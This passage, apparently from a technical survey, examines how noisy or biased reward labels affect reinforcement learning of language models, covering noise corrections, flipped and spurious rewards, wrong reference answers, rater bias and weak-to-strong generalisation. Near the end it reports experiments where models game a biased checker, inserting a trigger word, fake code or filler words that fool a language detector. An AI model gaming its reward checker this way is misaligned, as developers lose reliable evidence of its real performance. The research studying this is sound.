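Cai and colleagues' second method, the forward correction, needs only the false negative rate, FN. It replaces the advantage with a weight of FN for an accepted output and FN − 1 for a rejected one. If FN is 30%, the weights are +0.3 and −0.7. The average weight is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for right outputs and −J for wrong ones. The method lowers the probability of wrong outputs, which shifts probability to right ones, and it avoids dividing by J, which may be close to zero.

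These weights are the recorded reward minus a constant, 1 − FN, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient. On average, the forward correction therefore pushes in the same direction as the uncorrected policy gradient. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the correction's practical effect to small batches, limits on the size of each update, and the penalty. For example, if the checker rejects all eight rollouts, GRPO does nothing, while the forward correction makes all eight less likely.

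To estimate the false negative rate during training, they use a small language model to recheck a random 10% of the rejected answers. Suppose the rule-based checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the language model judges 12 of the 70 rechecked answers to be correct. That implies about 120 wrongly rejected answers, for a false negative rate of 120/(300 + 120), or about 29%. The estimate assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer and that the language model's judgments are correct.

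The next table gives their average first-attempt accuracy over six mathematics tests. "Appeals" means the second model's verdict replaces the checker's when the two differ.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
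| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. With eight attempts per problem, it helped two of the four models and slightly hurt the other two. Appeals alone lowered first-attempt accuracy for three models, even though they should have removed false negatives. The gains therefore probably come more from the different form of update than from better labels.

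The gain was larger in a test with artificial errors. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the answer's format. Accuracy for the smaller Qwen model fell from 20.3% to 17.6% without correction and rose to 31.2% and 31.9% with the two corrections. But J was at least 0.35 for both formats, so the uncorrected run should also have improved according to the theory. Something other than a weaker gradient must have harmed that run, and the 14-point gap partly reflects this harm. Other researchers have since had less success with such corrections on real label errors, as the next section describes.

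### What the result depends on

The whole derivation assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of acceptance. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers, 5% of most wrong ones, and 90% of wrong answers in one particular style. If that style makes up a tenth of the wrong answers, the average false positive rate is 13.5% and J is a healthy 0.67. But answers in that style earn more than right ones. Training will first drive out the other wrong answers and then begin to replace right answers with the favoured style. Once only that style is left among the wrong answers, J is −0.1. (A later section deals with policies that learn to exploit a checker in this way.)

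Cai and colleagues give an expression for the resulting bias. Write w for the weight an output receives and G for the direction that makes it more likely. Among outputs that are equally right or wrong, the average update is

average of w × average of G + covariance of w and G

The theory accounts for the first term, but its corrections don't remove the covariance. The covariance is zero if the checker's errors are unrelated to anything the policy can change. Otherwise, it reinforces whatever feature leads the checker to give undeserved rewards.

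El Mansouri and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption fails for real reward models. One of their two mathematics reward models, AceMath-7B-RM, had estimated error rates of 2% and 39%, for a J of 0.59. The other, based on Llama 3.1, had rates of 22% and 32%, for a J of 0.46. Without correction, policies should have learned faster from AceMath. But Llama-3.2-1B reached 52.5% with AceMath and 64.0% with the other model, and Qwen3-0.6B also did slightly worse with AceMath. The estimated error rates may be wrong, because the researchers produced their wrong answers by corrupting correct ones. A reward model may detect these artificial errors more easily than the mistakes a policy would make.

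The error rates must also stay fixed, or at least keep J positive. Rad and colleagues point out that if the rates change, their equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but a positive J at the start doesn't guarantee the final outcome. They kept the rates fixed in their experiment. J can also differ between questions. On a question with a wrong reference answer, where J is 0 or below, the theory doesn't guarantee improvement, however high the average J is over the dataset.

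Rad and colleagues advise developers to estimate J early, because extra computing power can't help if J is zero or negative. With true error rates of 10% and 30%, hand-checking 100 right and 100 wrong outputs would put J at 0.6, give or take 0.11. Distinguishing a J of 0.1 from zero would take about 200 of each. The outputs should come from the current policy, and the developer would need to repeat the check as training changes its outputs.

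## The dispute over how much noise reasoning models tolerate

In theory, a policy can learn from a checker that flips 40% of its marks, but the policy learns slowly and may get worse on any question whose reference answer is wrong. In 2025 two groups reported that language models improved at mathematics almost as much with badly corrupted rewards as with correct ones. Zhu and Kang objected in 2026 that one group's "wrong" training labels were often right and that the other group had simulated an unrealistic kind of error.

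### Training with 40% of the rewards reversed

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 57,000 math problems. They used PPO, an older relative of GRPO in which a second network predicts each answer's reward and the policy learns from the difference between that prediction and the reward received. The model started at about 5% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Its best score during training was 75.85% with correct rewards and 72.02% with 40% of rewards flipped. Training collapsed when 50% of rewards were flipped.

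When the researchers flipped the rewards for a question, they flipped them for all four rollouts, so every wrong answer to that question earned 1 and every right answer earned 0.

In another experiment, they stopped checking answers. They listed 40 phrases that often appear in careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", and gave the model 1/40 of a point for each one it used, minus a penalty for repetition. The model's best score was 70.21%. The score later fell because the model kept going back over its reasoning until it hit the length limit, sometimes after it had already found the right answer.

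Lv and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to reason during pretraining, while learning to predict large amounts of text, and that reinforcement learning mainly encouraged it to use this ability. They also suggest that a solution with a wrong final answer can contain reasoning worth rewarding. The result of the flip experiment can be explained without this second idea, because right answers still receive higher rewards than wrong ones on average when 40% of rewards are flipped.

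The researchers also report some tolerance on open-ended questions, where a reward model scored the answers. A policy trained with an 85% accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75% accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and one trained with a 65% accurate model by 25%. With 200 test questions, the sampling error on these margins is up to 7 points, so the 4% result is compatible with no difference or a fairly large one.

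Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, tolerated noise poorly in the same math experiment. *Checking the Checkers* points out that its training collapsed at 30% flips, although J was 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning. Lv and colleagues therefore limit their claim to models that already reason well.

### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining, using several rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer.

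| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer most of the model's own rollouts gave | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer used as the reference | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO and PPO that limits how far one round of training can move a probability. Without clipping, random rewards should average out to no change. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction and the model would write a certain word with a probability of 90%. A 20% increase would take it to 108%, which is impossible, so the limit never blocks an upward push. It does block downward pushes below 72%. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the word tends to become more likely. Clipping can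 therefore strengthen habits that the model picked up in pretraining, and if those habits are good for mathematics, the model's score rises.

In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the researchers say the gains don't generalise beyond Qwen models. They also found that, without any training, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the random rewards did.

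Random rewards helped in Shao and colleagues' experiments but led to collapse in Lv and colleagues'. The model and the training method both differed, so either could be the reason. Zhu and Kang obscure this disagreement by writing in their introduction that Lv and colleagues' model learned from random rewards with a 3% loss. That loss occurred when 40% of the rewards were flipped.

### Wrong labels that were right

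Shao and colleagues had taken their wrong reference answers from mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer sheet listed only one. In other cases the checker hadn't recognised the right answer in a different format.

They then screened the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program compared the "wrong" label with the list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that the program hadn't matched. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of these judgments by hand and found no errors, so GPT-5's error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. The screening removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong references. If 16.4% were the true rate, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of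 the time. Some correct labels may therefore remain in the dataset, and Zhu and Kang describe the 16.4% as a minimum.

They trained the same model with GRPO for three passes over the data. With only wrong references, it scored lower than with correct ones by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC (the last two are American mathematics competitions). Shao and colleagues' figures imply a gap of only 5 points on MATH-500. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, wrong references also beat format rewards by 10.3 points. After the cleaning, wrong references did no better than format rewards and were as much as 5.6 points worse.

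The loss increased steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe.

They describe the cause as a loop of confirmation bias. The wrong references were mistakes the model already tended to make, so it earned about two and a half times as much reward from them as from correct references. Its solutions also got shorter, with the average length on AIME falling from 1,343 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 932.

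Even so, the model trained only on wrong references did slightly better than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. A checker with wrong references still gives no reward to answers it can't parse, so training with it can teach the model to format its answers properly. With several attempts per problem, the untrained model scored up to 6.1 points higher than the model trained on wrong references. Training on correct references increased the number of problems the model could solve.

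Random references did much more damage. When Zhu and Kang used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the answer to each problem, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training. Unlike the random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, which ignored what the model wrote, a random reference rewards a rollout only if it happens to give that number. If one rollout in 16 does, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.9, so a few lucky guesses can push the model strongly towards guessing.

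### Five algorithms and a database task

Zhu and Kang also tested whether a better algorithm could make up for wrong references. They trained on data in which 50% of the references were wrong, using five variants of GRPO: Dr. GRPO, TIS, DAPO, SAPO and the forward correction of Cai and colleagues. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct references.

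The forward correction result is the most informative, because Zhu and Kang gave the correction the true noise rate. The correction assumes that every right answer is equally likely to be rejected. But when some reference answers are wrong, the checker rejects every right answer to those questions and none to the others, so the average rate is wrong for both groups.

The test is less informative about clipping, which DAPO and SAPO change. The published settings show one update for each batch of 64 questions. Clipping compares the current policy with the one that generated the rollouts, and the two are identical at the first update. The clipping limits should therefore have had almost no effect in any of these runs, and the mechanism Shao and colleagues propose for gains from random rewards also had little chance to operate.

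Zhu and Kang studied naturally occurring errors in BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions that a model has to translate into database queries. The checker runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. One researcher reviewed 600 training items and proposed corrections, which a second researcher verified. They found errors in 372 items, or 62%.

They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions and tested them on a separate set that others had corrected. Training on the corrected items raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points. With about 500 test questions, the sampling error on one score is about 2 points, so the smallest gain might be partly luck, but all five models improved. The forward correction didn't reliably help here either, and it left the models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on corrected data.

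The BIRD result is the strongest evidence on Zhu and Kang's side because nobody designed the errors for an experiment and the models were far larger than those in the mathematics experiments. Most of the mathematics models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Why both results can be right

Flipped rewards and wrong references affect a policy differently. If a checker flips each rollout's reward independently 40% of the time, J is 0.2 on every question, so training on each question still favors correct answers on average. Lv and colleagues' flips were harsher, because J is −1 on a flipped question. That is worse than the −0.29 calculated earlier for a wrong reference that matches a common mistake.

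The flips did little harm because the policy had almost no chance to learn from any particular one. Lv and colleagues show 150 updates with a batch size of 128. If that means 128 questions per update, training covered about 19,000 questions, a third of the dataset, and the policy saw each question at most once. The policy could learn only something general from a flipped question, such as that careless work earns reward, and three unflipped questions taught the opposite for every two flipped ones.

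A wrong reference stays the same each time the question comes up, so Zhu and Kang's training rewarded the same mistakes on all three passes through their mathematics data and all ten through their BIRD data. The mistakes may also have resembled one another. If the model often goes wrong by skipping steps, many of the wrong references will reward skipped steps, which would fit the shorter solutions that Zhu and Kang observed.

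*Checking the Checkers* likewise concludes that the type of error can reconcile most of the conflicting results, but it also cites results that complicate this explanation. Lv and colleagues had argued that flipping individual rollouts hardly counts as noise, because it only makes rewards sparser. In programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues, however, flipping 10% of individual rollouts led to a drop of 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best reward within 2 points of the clean run.

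The difference may come from how GRPO compares rollouts. If the rollouts for a question are all right or all wrong, flipping the whole group's rewards leaves them equal, so the policy still learns nothing from that question. Flipping single rewards does most of its damage on these questions. In an all-wrong group, for example, it makes GRPO strongly reinforce a wrong answer. PPO doesn't compare rollouts within a group, so Lv and colleagues' results may not carry over to GRPO.

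### Wrong answers the policy never gives

The damage from a wrong reference also depends on whether the policy ever produces that answer (an active reference) or not (an inactive one). Yang and colleagues tested both kinds on Qwen3-4B-Base with 800 math questions. They used strings the model was very unlikely to write as inactive references. For each active reference, they took a wrong answer from the model's current rollouts, so the reference changed as the policy changed.

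The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge. The untrained model averaged 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the others.

| Wrong references | Correct references left | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 720 | 44.5% | 38.2% | 60.9% | 56.8% |
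| 30% | 560 | 38.7% | 37.0% | 58.0% | 52.6% |
| 50% | 400 | 36.1% | 35.5% | 57.2% | 49.1% |
| 70% | 240 | 36.8% | 35.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% |
| 90% | 80 | 36.2% | 21.7% | 51.8% | 25.8% |

Training on active wrong references never did better than training on inactive ones, but in mathematics the difference was less than 2 points at noise rates from 30% to 70%. At 90%, active wrong references left the model worse than it started, while inactive ones still improved it by 11.4 points.

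A rough calculation with J gives a similar turning point. If J is 1 on questions with correct references and −0.29 on the rest, as in the earlier example, the average reaches zero when 78% of references are wrong. The match is partly luck, since the percentages in that example are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a policy can improve overall even when more than half of its references are wrong.

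Yang and colleagues derive a threshold of their own from how questions influence one another. A policy that learns to solve a sound question may also get better at a similar question with a wrong reference. Training favours the right answer on the badly labeled questions as long as their share stays below

γ·G_c / (γ·G_c + G_n)

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on sound and badly labeled questions, and γ measures how much a lesson from one question carries over to another. If the advantages are equally large and γ is 1, the threshold is 50%. If γ is 0.5, it falls to 33%. With inactive references G_n is zero, so the threshold is 100%.

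The proof assumes the policy is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference. Zhu and Kang's dataset probably violates this assumption, because their model earned far more reward from the wrong references than from the right ones. That could explain why they saw a clear loss in mathematics at every noise level.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, at a noise rate of 50%, accuracy on the badly labeled questions at first rose almost as fast as on the correctly labeled ones. They used this to correct reference answers during training, replacing a question's reference with the policy's most common answer when that answer stayed the same and became more frequent. This raised the average mathematics score at 50% active noise from 35.5% to 41.9%, a larger improvement than Zhu and Kang got from any of their five algorithms. But where the policy's most common answer is wrong,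 the method would confirm the error.

### How large the loss is

A loss of about 3 points at 50% noise does not sound destructive. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 71 points, and flipping 40% of them reduced that gain by 3.8 points, or about 5%.

But much of that gain had little to do with right answers. The starting score of 5% is implausibly low as a measure of this model's mathematical ability, given that the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base scored 52.6% on the same test before Yang and colleagues trained it. The checker reads only answers inside a particular tag, so much of the improvement probably came from the model learning to use the tag. Training with the phrase reward, which ignored the answers, raised the score to 70.21%. Checking the answers added only 5.6 points, and the 40% flips removed about two thirds of those.

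Zhu and Kang's results lead to a similar conclusion. Correct references beat format rewards by roughly 3 to 8 points, so a 3-point loss removes between two fifths and nearly all of that gain. "Destructive" fairly describes the effect on the gain, but not the effect on the total score.

The small differences are hard to measure. A score of 75% on 500 questions has a sampling error of about 2 points. Lv and colleagues also compared the best scores reached during training, which tend to overstate performance. The AIME tests from 2024 and 2025 have 60 questions in total, so Zhu and Kang's 10-point loss amounts to six questions. The steady decline across noise levels and benchmarks is better evidence than any single gap, but it doesn't establish that 10% noise does noticeable harm.

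### Missing labels or misleading ones

Replacing half of the references also removes half of the correct ones. Zhu and Kang report no run on the correct half alone, which would separate the effect of losing correct references from the effect of training on wrong ones. On BIRD, that run would have used the 228 items that needed no correction. If it had matched training on the corrected set of 600, the damage would have come from the wrong references, and deleting them would have been enough.

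Yang and colleagues' inactive references approximate this comparison, since they give the policy nothing to learn from. By that measure, most of the loss in mathematics between 10% and 50% noise came from missing labels. But a question with an inactive reference still takes up a place in the batch, so each update is based on fewer useful rollouts. A smaller clean dataset with full batches might have done better.

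*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it would. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained repeatedly on the same eight math problems, gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 in about 300 updates. A run with 2,048 problems scored no higher at that stage. If so few labels are enough for a Qwen model, losing half of several thousand should do little harm, and the drop Zhu and Kang found at 50% noise must come mainly from the wrong references.

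More data helped somewhat in Yang and colleagues' experiment. With half of the references wrong and active, going from 800 to 4,000 questions raised the mathematics average from 35.5% to 37.8%, still well below the 44.5% the model reached with 720 correct references and 80 inactive ones.

Rahman and colleagues also tested wrong references, replacing correct answers with the model's own most common mistake. With up to 30% wrong references, most of their models scored close to what they reached with correct ones. The Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong. This need not contradict Zhu and Kang, because the two groups emphasise different comparisons. A model can improve on its starting point at 70% noise and still fall short of a model trained on correct answers. The nominal noise rate may also overstate the true one. If 16.4% of the supposed mistakes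 were correct, as in Shao and colleagues' data, then the true rate at 70% nominal noise was about 59%.

### Learning or pretraining

Llama models did worse in Rahman and colleagues' experiments too. Their results in mathematics and science got worse once half of the references were wrong. In mathematics, their training reward rose almost equally fast at every noise level, which suggests that the models were memorising the references, right or wrong. Many of their correct answers also came with reasoning that didn't support them, according to a language model the researchers used to judge the solutions.

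The researchers then tried to give Llama-3.2-3B what it lacked by continuing its pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and training it on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. The model then improved even when 70% of the references were wrong. When it was given the worked solutions without the extra pretraining, it didn't improve meaningfully at that noise level. This is stronger evidence than the contrast between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many other ways, because the researchers changed the preparation of a single model.

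So a good part of the apparent tolerance reflects ability that the model already had, though it is less clear what kind of ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that some of the reported gains are unreliable because of contamination: the models had seen test problems during pretraining. A reward that merely prompts a model to recall those problems would then raise its score. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) claims to locate the parts of a Qwen model that carry out such recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, and real learning would produce the same pattern.

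Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree that contamination is the whole explanation. They report that random or misleading rewards can help even without contamination, and that making a model more confident isn't enough to improve it. Zhu and Kang included both older competition problems and ones published after their model's last update, which it can't have memorised.

Where the ability comes from matters most to a developer when choosing a test. A model that improves with random rewards will also improve with poor labels, so its improvement is almost no evidence of the labels' quality. A run with a format reward is inexpensive and shows how much of the gain doesn't require correct answers. Only the gain beyond that can be credited to the labels.

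## Why errors that raters share do not average out

Wrong reference answers hurt reasoning models because training rewarded the same mistake each time a question came up. Human raters can also share a mistake, and then a thousand raters will mislabel the same pairs that ten would.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic errors in automatic checkers, and the same distinction works for raters. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is right, and systematic if the probability also depends on something else about the question or the output, such as length or format.

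As with Angluin and Laird's two kinds of item, systematic errors remain after averaging only where raters are wrong more than half the time.

### Two datasets with the same error rate

Two hypothetical datasets each have 22% of their labels wrong. In the first, each rater has a 22% chance of error on every item, independently of the other raters. In the second, raters err 10% of the time on the 85% of items that are straightforward and 90% of the time on the 15% that are misleading, which gives 8.5% + 13.5% = 22%.

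| Raters voting on each item | Wrong after the vote, independent errors | Wrong after the vote, misleading items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| 11 | 1.9% | 15.0% |
| No limit | 0% | 15% |

In the second dataset, adding raters corrects the labels on straightforward items but makes the labels on misleading items slightly worse, because the majority outvotes the one rater in ten who is right.

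The second dataset also looks better than the first, because two raters agree on 82% of its items, compared with 66% in the first. Agreement is high because two raters agree as often on items they both usually get wrong as on items they both usually get right. By the earlier conversion from agreement to error, 82% would imply an error rate of only 10%.

A developer who picks the reward model that scores higher on new labels from the same raters will pick one that has learned the raters' mistakes over a perfect one. The model that has learned the mistakes matches 90% of the new labels. The perfect model matches 90% of the labels on straightforward items but only 10% on misleading ones, or 78% overall.

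### What a shared bias costs in labels

The same limit applies when a developer averages labels to estimate a quantity. Write b for the bias, which is the gap between the average label that raters would give in the long run and the true average. Write σ² for the variance of a single label. The average of n independent labels misses the truth by b plus a random amount that has mean zero and variance σ²/n. Squaring the sum and averaging removes the cross term, which leaves

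expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

More labels shrink only the second term.

In the earlier case, a developer wants to know whether users prefer answers that include an example. A label is +1 if the rater chooses the answer with the example and −1 if not, and the true average is 0.2. Suppose the raters like examples more than the users do, and this changes 5% of all labels from −1 to +1. Each change adds 2 to a label, so the average rises to 0.3, a bias of 0.1. The variance of a single label is about 1.

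The squared error then cannot fall below 0.01, the level that 100 unbiased labels would achieve. 100 biased labels give the same error as 50 unbiased ones, 1,000 give the same error as 91, and a million give the same error as just under 100. If the same 5% of labels had instead flipped at random, the noise factor would be 1.23, so the developer could make up for the errors with 23% more labels.

In small datasets the bias matters less, because random variation contributes more error than the bias until n reaches σ²/b², which is 100 here and would be 2,500 for a bias of 0.02. A bias may also leave the answer to a simple question unchanged, as it does here, where the raters exaggerate a preference that users really have. But if the raters disliked examples enough to shift the average by −0.3, the conclusion would be reversed, and collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident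 in the wrong answer.

Some biases belong to one rater. If each of R raters has a private leaning, with variance τ² across raters, and each gives the same number of labels, the expected squared error becomes

b² + τ²/R + σ²/n

Suppose there is no shared bias and raters' private leanings have a standard deviation of 0.2. Then 10,000 labels from ten raters are about as informative as 240 unbiased ones, while 10,000 labels from 100 raters are as informative as 2,000. Hiring more raters therefore averages out their private leanings, which collecting more labels from the same raters doesn't do, but neither removes the shared bias b.

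### Which pairs the errors fall on

Wu tested whether the pattern of errors matters by swapping 30% of the training pairs in HH-RLHF, chosen by the gap between the two replies' scores. When the pairs with the smallest gaps were swapped, the smaller reward model, DeBERTa, reversed its ranking of 40% of test pairs. Swapping the pairs with the largest gaps reversed 23%, and swapping half of all pairs at random reversed 44%.

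Errors that follow a pattern can do much more damage than random ones, but they don't always. Wu concludes that structured corruption does far more damage than uniform noise at the same rate, which is true of swapping the closest pairs. Swapping the clearest pairs is just as structured, but it reversed about as many rankings as swapping 30% of pairs at random, which reversed 20% of rankings.

The experiment also doesn't imply that ordinary trouble with close calls does this much harm. Wu reversed the labels on all the closest pairs, whereas raters who can't tell two answers apart will choose the worse one about half the time. To do similar damage, raters would have to be consistently wrong about close pairs. Settling close calls by picking the longer answer causes a milder problem. Raters who do this may still be right half the time, but a reward model can learn to prefer longer answers from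 their labels.

Experiments on simulated robots give mixed results. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained policies on comparisons of short recordings of a robot's movement and flipped up to 40% of the labels. They compared three kinds of flips: random flips, flips on pairs that the reward model scored almost equally, and flips concentrated on recordings of similar movements. The table shows the total reward the robots earned after training, averaged over five runs.

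| Robot | Labels flipped | Random flips | Flips on closest scores | Flips on similar movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 30% | 473 | 182 | 381 |
| HalfCheetah | 40% | 309 | 2 | 270 |
| Walker | 30% | 363 | 498 | 517 |
| Walker | 40% | 120 | 113 | 360 |
| Quadruped | 30% | 313 | 195 | 214 |
| Quadruped | 40% | 102 | 120 | 89 |

The collapse on HalfCheetah at 40% is far too large to be chance, but many of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs. RIME, the method used in these tests, was also designed for random flips. It discards or reverses labels that contradict the reward model's predictions, but those predictions are little help when the model scores both recordings almost equally. Part of the damage may therefore come from RIME's filter missing these errors. On HalfCheetah, RIME did not come first in 94% of comparisons with three methods that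 have no such filter.

In another test, Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the rater for CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The rater got 46% of comparisons wrong, yet the policy scored −201, not far below the −46 it scored with a rater that was wrong less than 1% of the time. When 46% of the labels were flipped at random, it scored −2,237. Most of the rater's mistakes involved nearly identical images, so the policy could still learn from the labels which of two clearly different positions was better. An error rate close to 50% can therefore do little harm if the errors fall on comparisons where the choice hardly matters.

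Errors linked to a visible feature of the answers are more dangerous than random ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* flipped preference labels according to features such as answer length. With 40% of labels flipped, the accuracy of DPO on the UltraFeedback dataset fell from 68.2% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing. The paper doesn't compare this with random flips, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the pattern in the flips.

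A learner can sometimes undo a patterned error. *When Human Preferences Flip* trains a second model to estimate the probability that each pair's label is flipped, then discounts or reverses the label. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy after this correction was 70.8%. But the second model used answer length, which was closely linked to the flips in the experiment. A developer with real labels has to guess which feature misled the raters. If raters keep choosing long answers, either long answers are better or the raters are biased towards length, and the developer can't tell which from the labels alone.

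### Errors that keep the order

Only the gap between two scores matters, so a bias distorts a comparison only when it favours one of the answers. Raters who give every answer one point too many do no harm, except at the top of the scale, where an answer that deserves a 4 and one that deserves a 5 both get a 5.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested a related kind of error on comparisons graded from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). Its "systematic shift" moves a grade one step up or down with equal probability. When the researchers applied this shift to every training label, the reward model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. The lowest score at any shift rate tested was 80.8%. When they made every label random, the score fell to 53.2%.

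The shifts could turn a grade of +1 into 0 or +2, but not −1, so they never reversed a preference. The paper attributes the result to the model's adjustable boundaries between grades, which it says absorb systematic biases, but these shifts added little overall bias. The result is good evidence that a reward model tolerates confusion about how much better one answer is than another. A stricter test would shift every grade towards the longer answer, turning some slight preferences into ties and some ties into preferences for the longer answer.

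### Students that outperform their supervisors

Experiments with language models as raters have shown that a network can judge better than its raters, which it could not do if it copied their mistakes. In 2023 Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a much weaker one and called the outcome weak-to-strong generalisation. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model supervised only by a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. For example, if the weak model scored 60% and the strong one would score 90% with correct labels, a score of 75% would recover half the gap.

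This is surprising because a weak model's errors follow from what it fails to understand, so it will often make the same mistake on similar questions instead of erring at random. But a pattern in those errors matters only if the strong model can learn it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work that centres on this condition, in which the strong model improves on the weak one when it cannot fit the weak one's mistakes. Other theories assume that the strong model has more capacity or stronger regularisation, or that its training stops before it has absorbed the errors.

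In the dataset with 15% misleading items, if the student can't distinguish those items from straightforward ones, the labels have the same effect on it as ordinary labels with a 22% flip rate. With enough of them, it can learn the correct rule and outperform the raters even on the misleading items. But if the student can recognise the misleading items, for example because they all contain a confident wrong answer, it will learn to get them wrong too.

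But even then the student errs on only 15% of items, while a single rater errs on 22%, because training has averaged out the random errors. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor while retaining all of the supervisor's systematic mistakes. Detecting this requires testing the student separately on the items that mislead the supervisor, because an overall score can't show it.

Researchers have tried to make the student rely more on what it already knows. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes an extra training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, and argues that it matters whether the student already knows the correct answer. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) addresses supervisors with systematic biases, which it says most earlier work leaves out, and proposes retraining the student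 on the examples where the student is most confident. Both approaches depend on the student not sharing the supervisor's bias. That may be a reasonable assumption when the supervisor is a small model with odd gaps in its knowledge. It is less safe when the supervisors are people and the student learned from text that people wrote, since the supervisors and the text could share a widespread misconception.

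### When a checker's bias does lasting harm

Experimenters can study shared errors in isolation by building a bias into an automatic checker. Egashira and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With a perfect checker, the share of correct answers rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors slowed training without much effect on the final result, as the theory predicts. The effect of systematic errors depended on what the checker got wrong.

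Rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, the models learned to avoid the format and then improved as usual. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so its false negative rate was close to 100% at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

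Unfair rewards did more damage, because nothing in training pushed the policy away from them. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word to reasoning that was mostly sound, and accuracy levelled off below that of clean training. When the trigger word was "python", they wrote code-like text with a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

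To explain this difference, the researchers used a perfect checker to compare outputs that already contained a phrase with those that did not. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if the phrase tended to appear in wrong answers, and to a plateau if it tended to appear in right ones. A rare phrase that tended to appear in wrong answers faded during training and did little harm.

Accepting near misses also produced a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors, so that the checker accepted only near misses that were too high, or only those that were too low. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final results worse, possibly because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate. The initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of the harm to training, even for the same kind of mistake.

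When raters compare two answers, unfair rewards can't be separated so neatly from unfair rejections, because an unfair win for one answer is an unfair loss for the other.

### Length, agreement and confidence

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. It attributes much of this to raters who lack the knowledge or time to judge the answers properly.

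Length and score were only weakly correlated in Wu's original reward model (0.16), and some of that correlation may be justified, because longer answers can be more complete. But the correlation rose to 0.22 when Wu swapped 10% of the labels at random and to 0.29 at 30%. Random swaps should weaken a preference for length as much as a preference for accuracy, but length may be easier to learn when few labels are informative. If so, random errors can make a shared bias more prominent in the reward model, even though they don't add to the bias in the labels.

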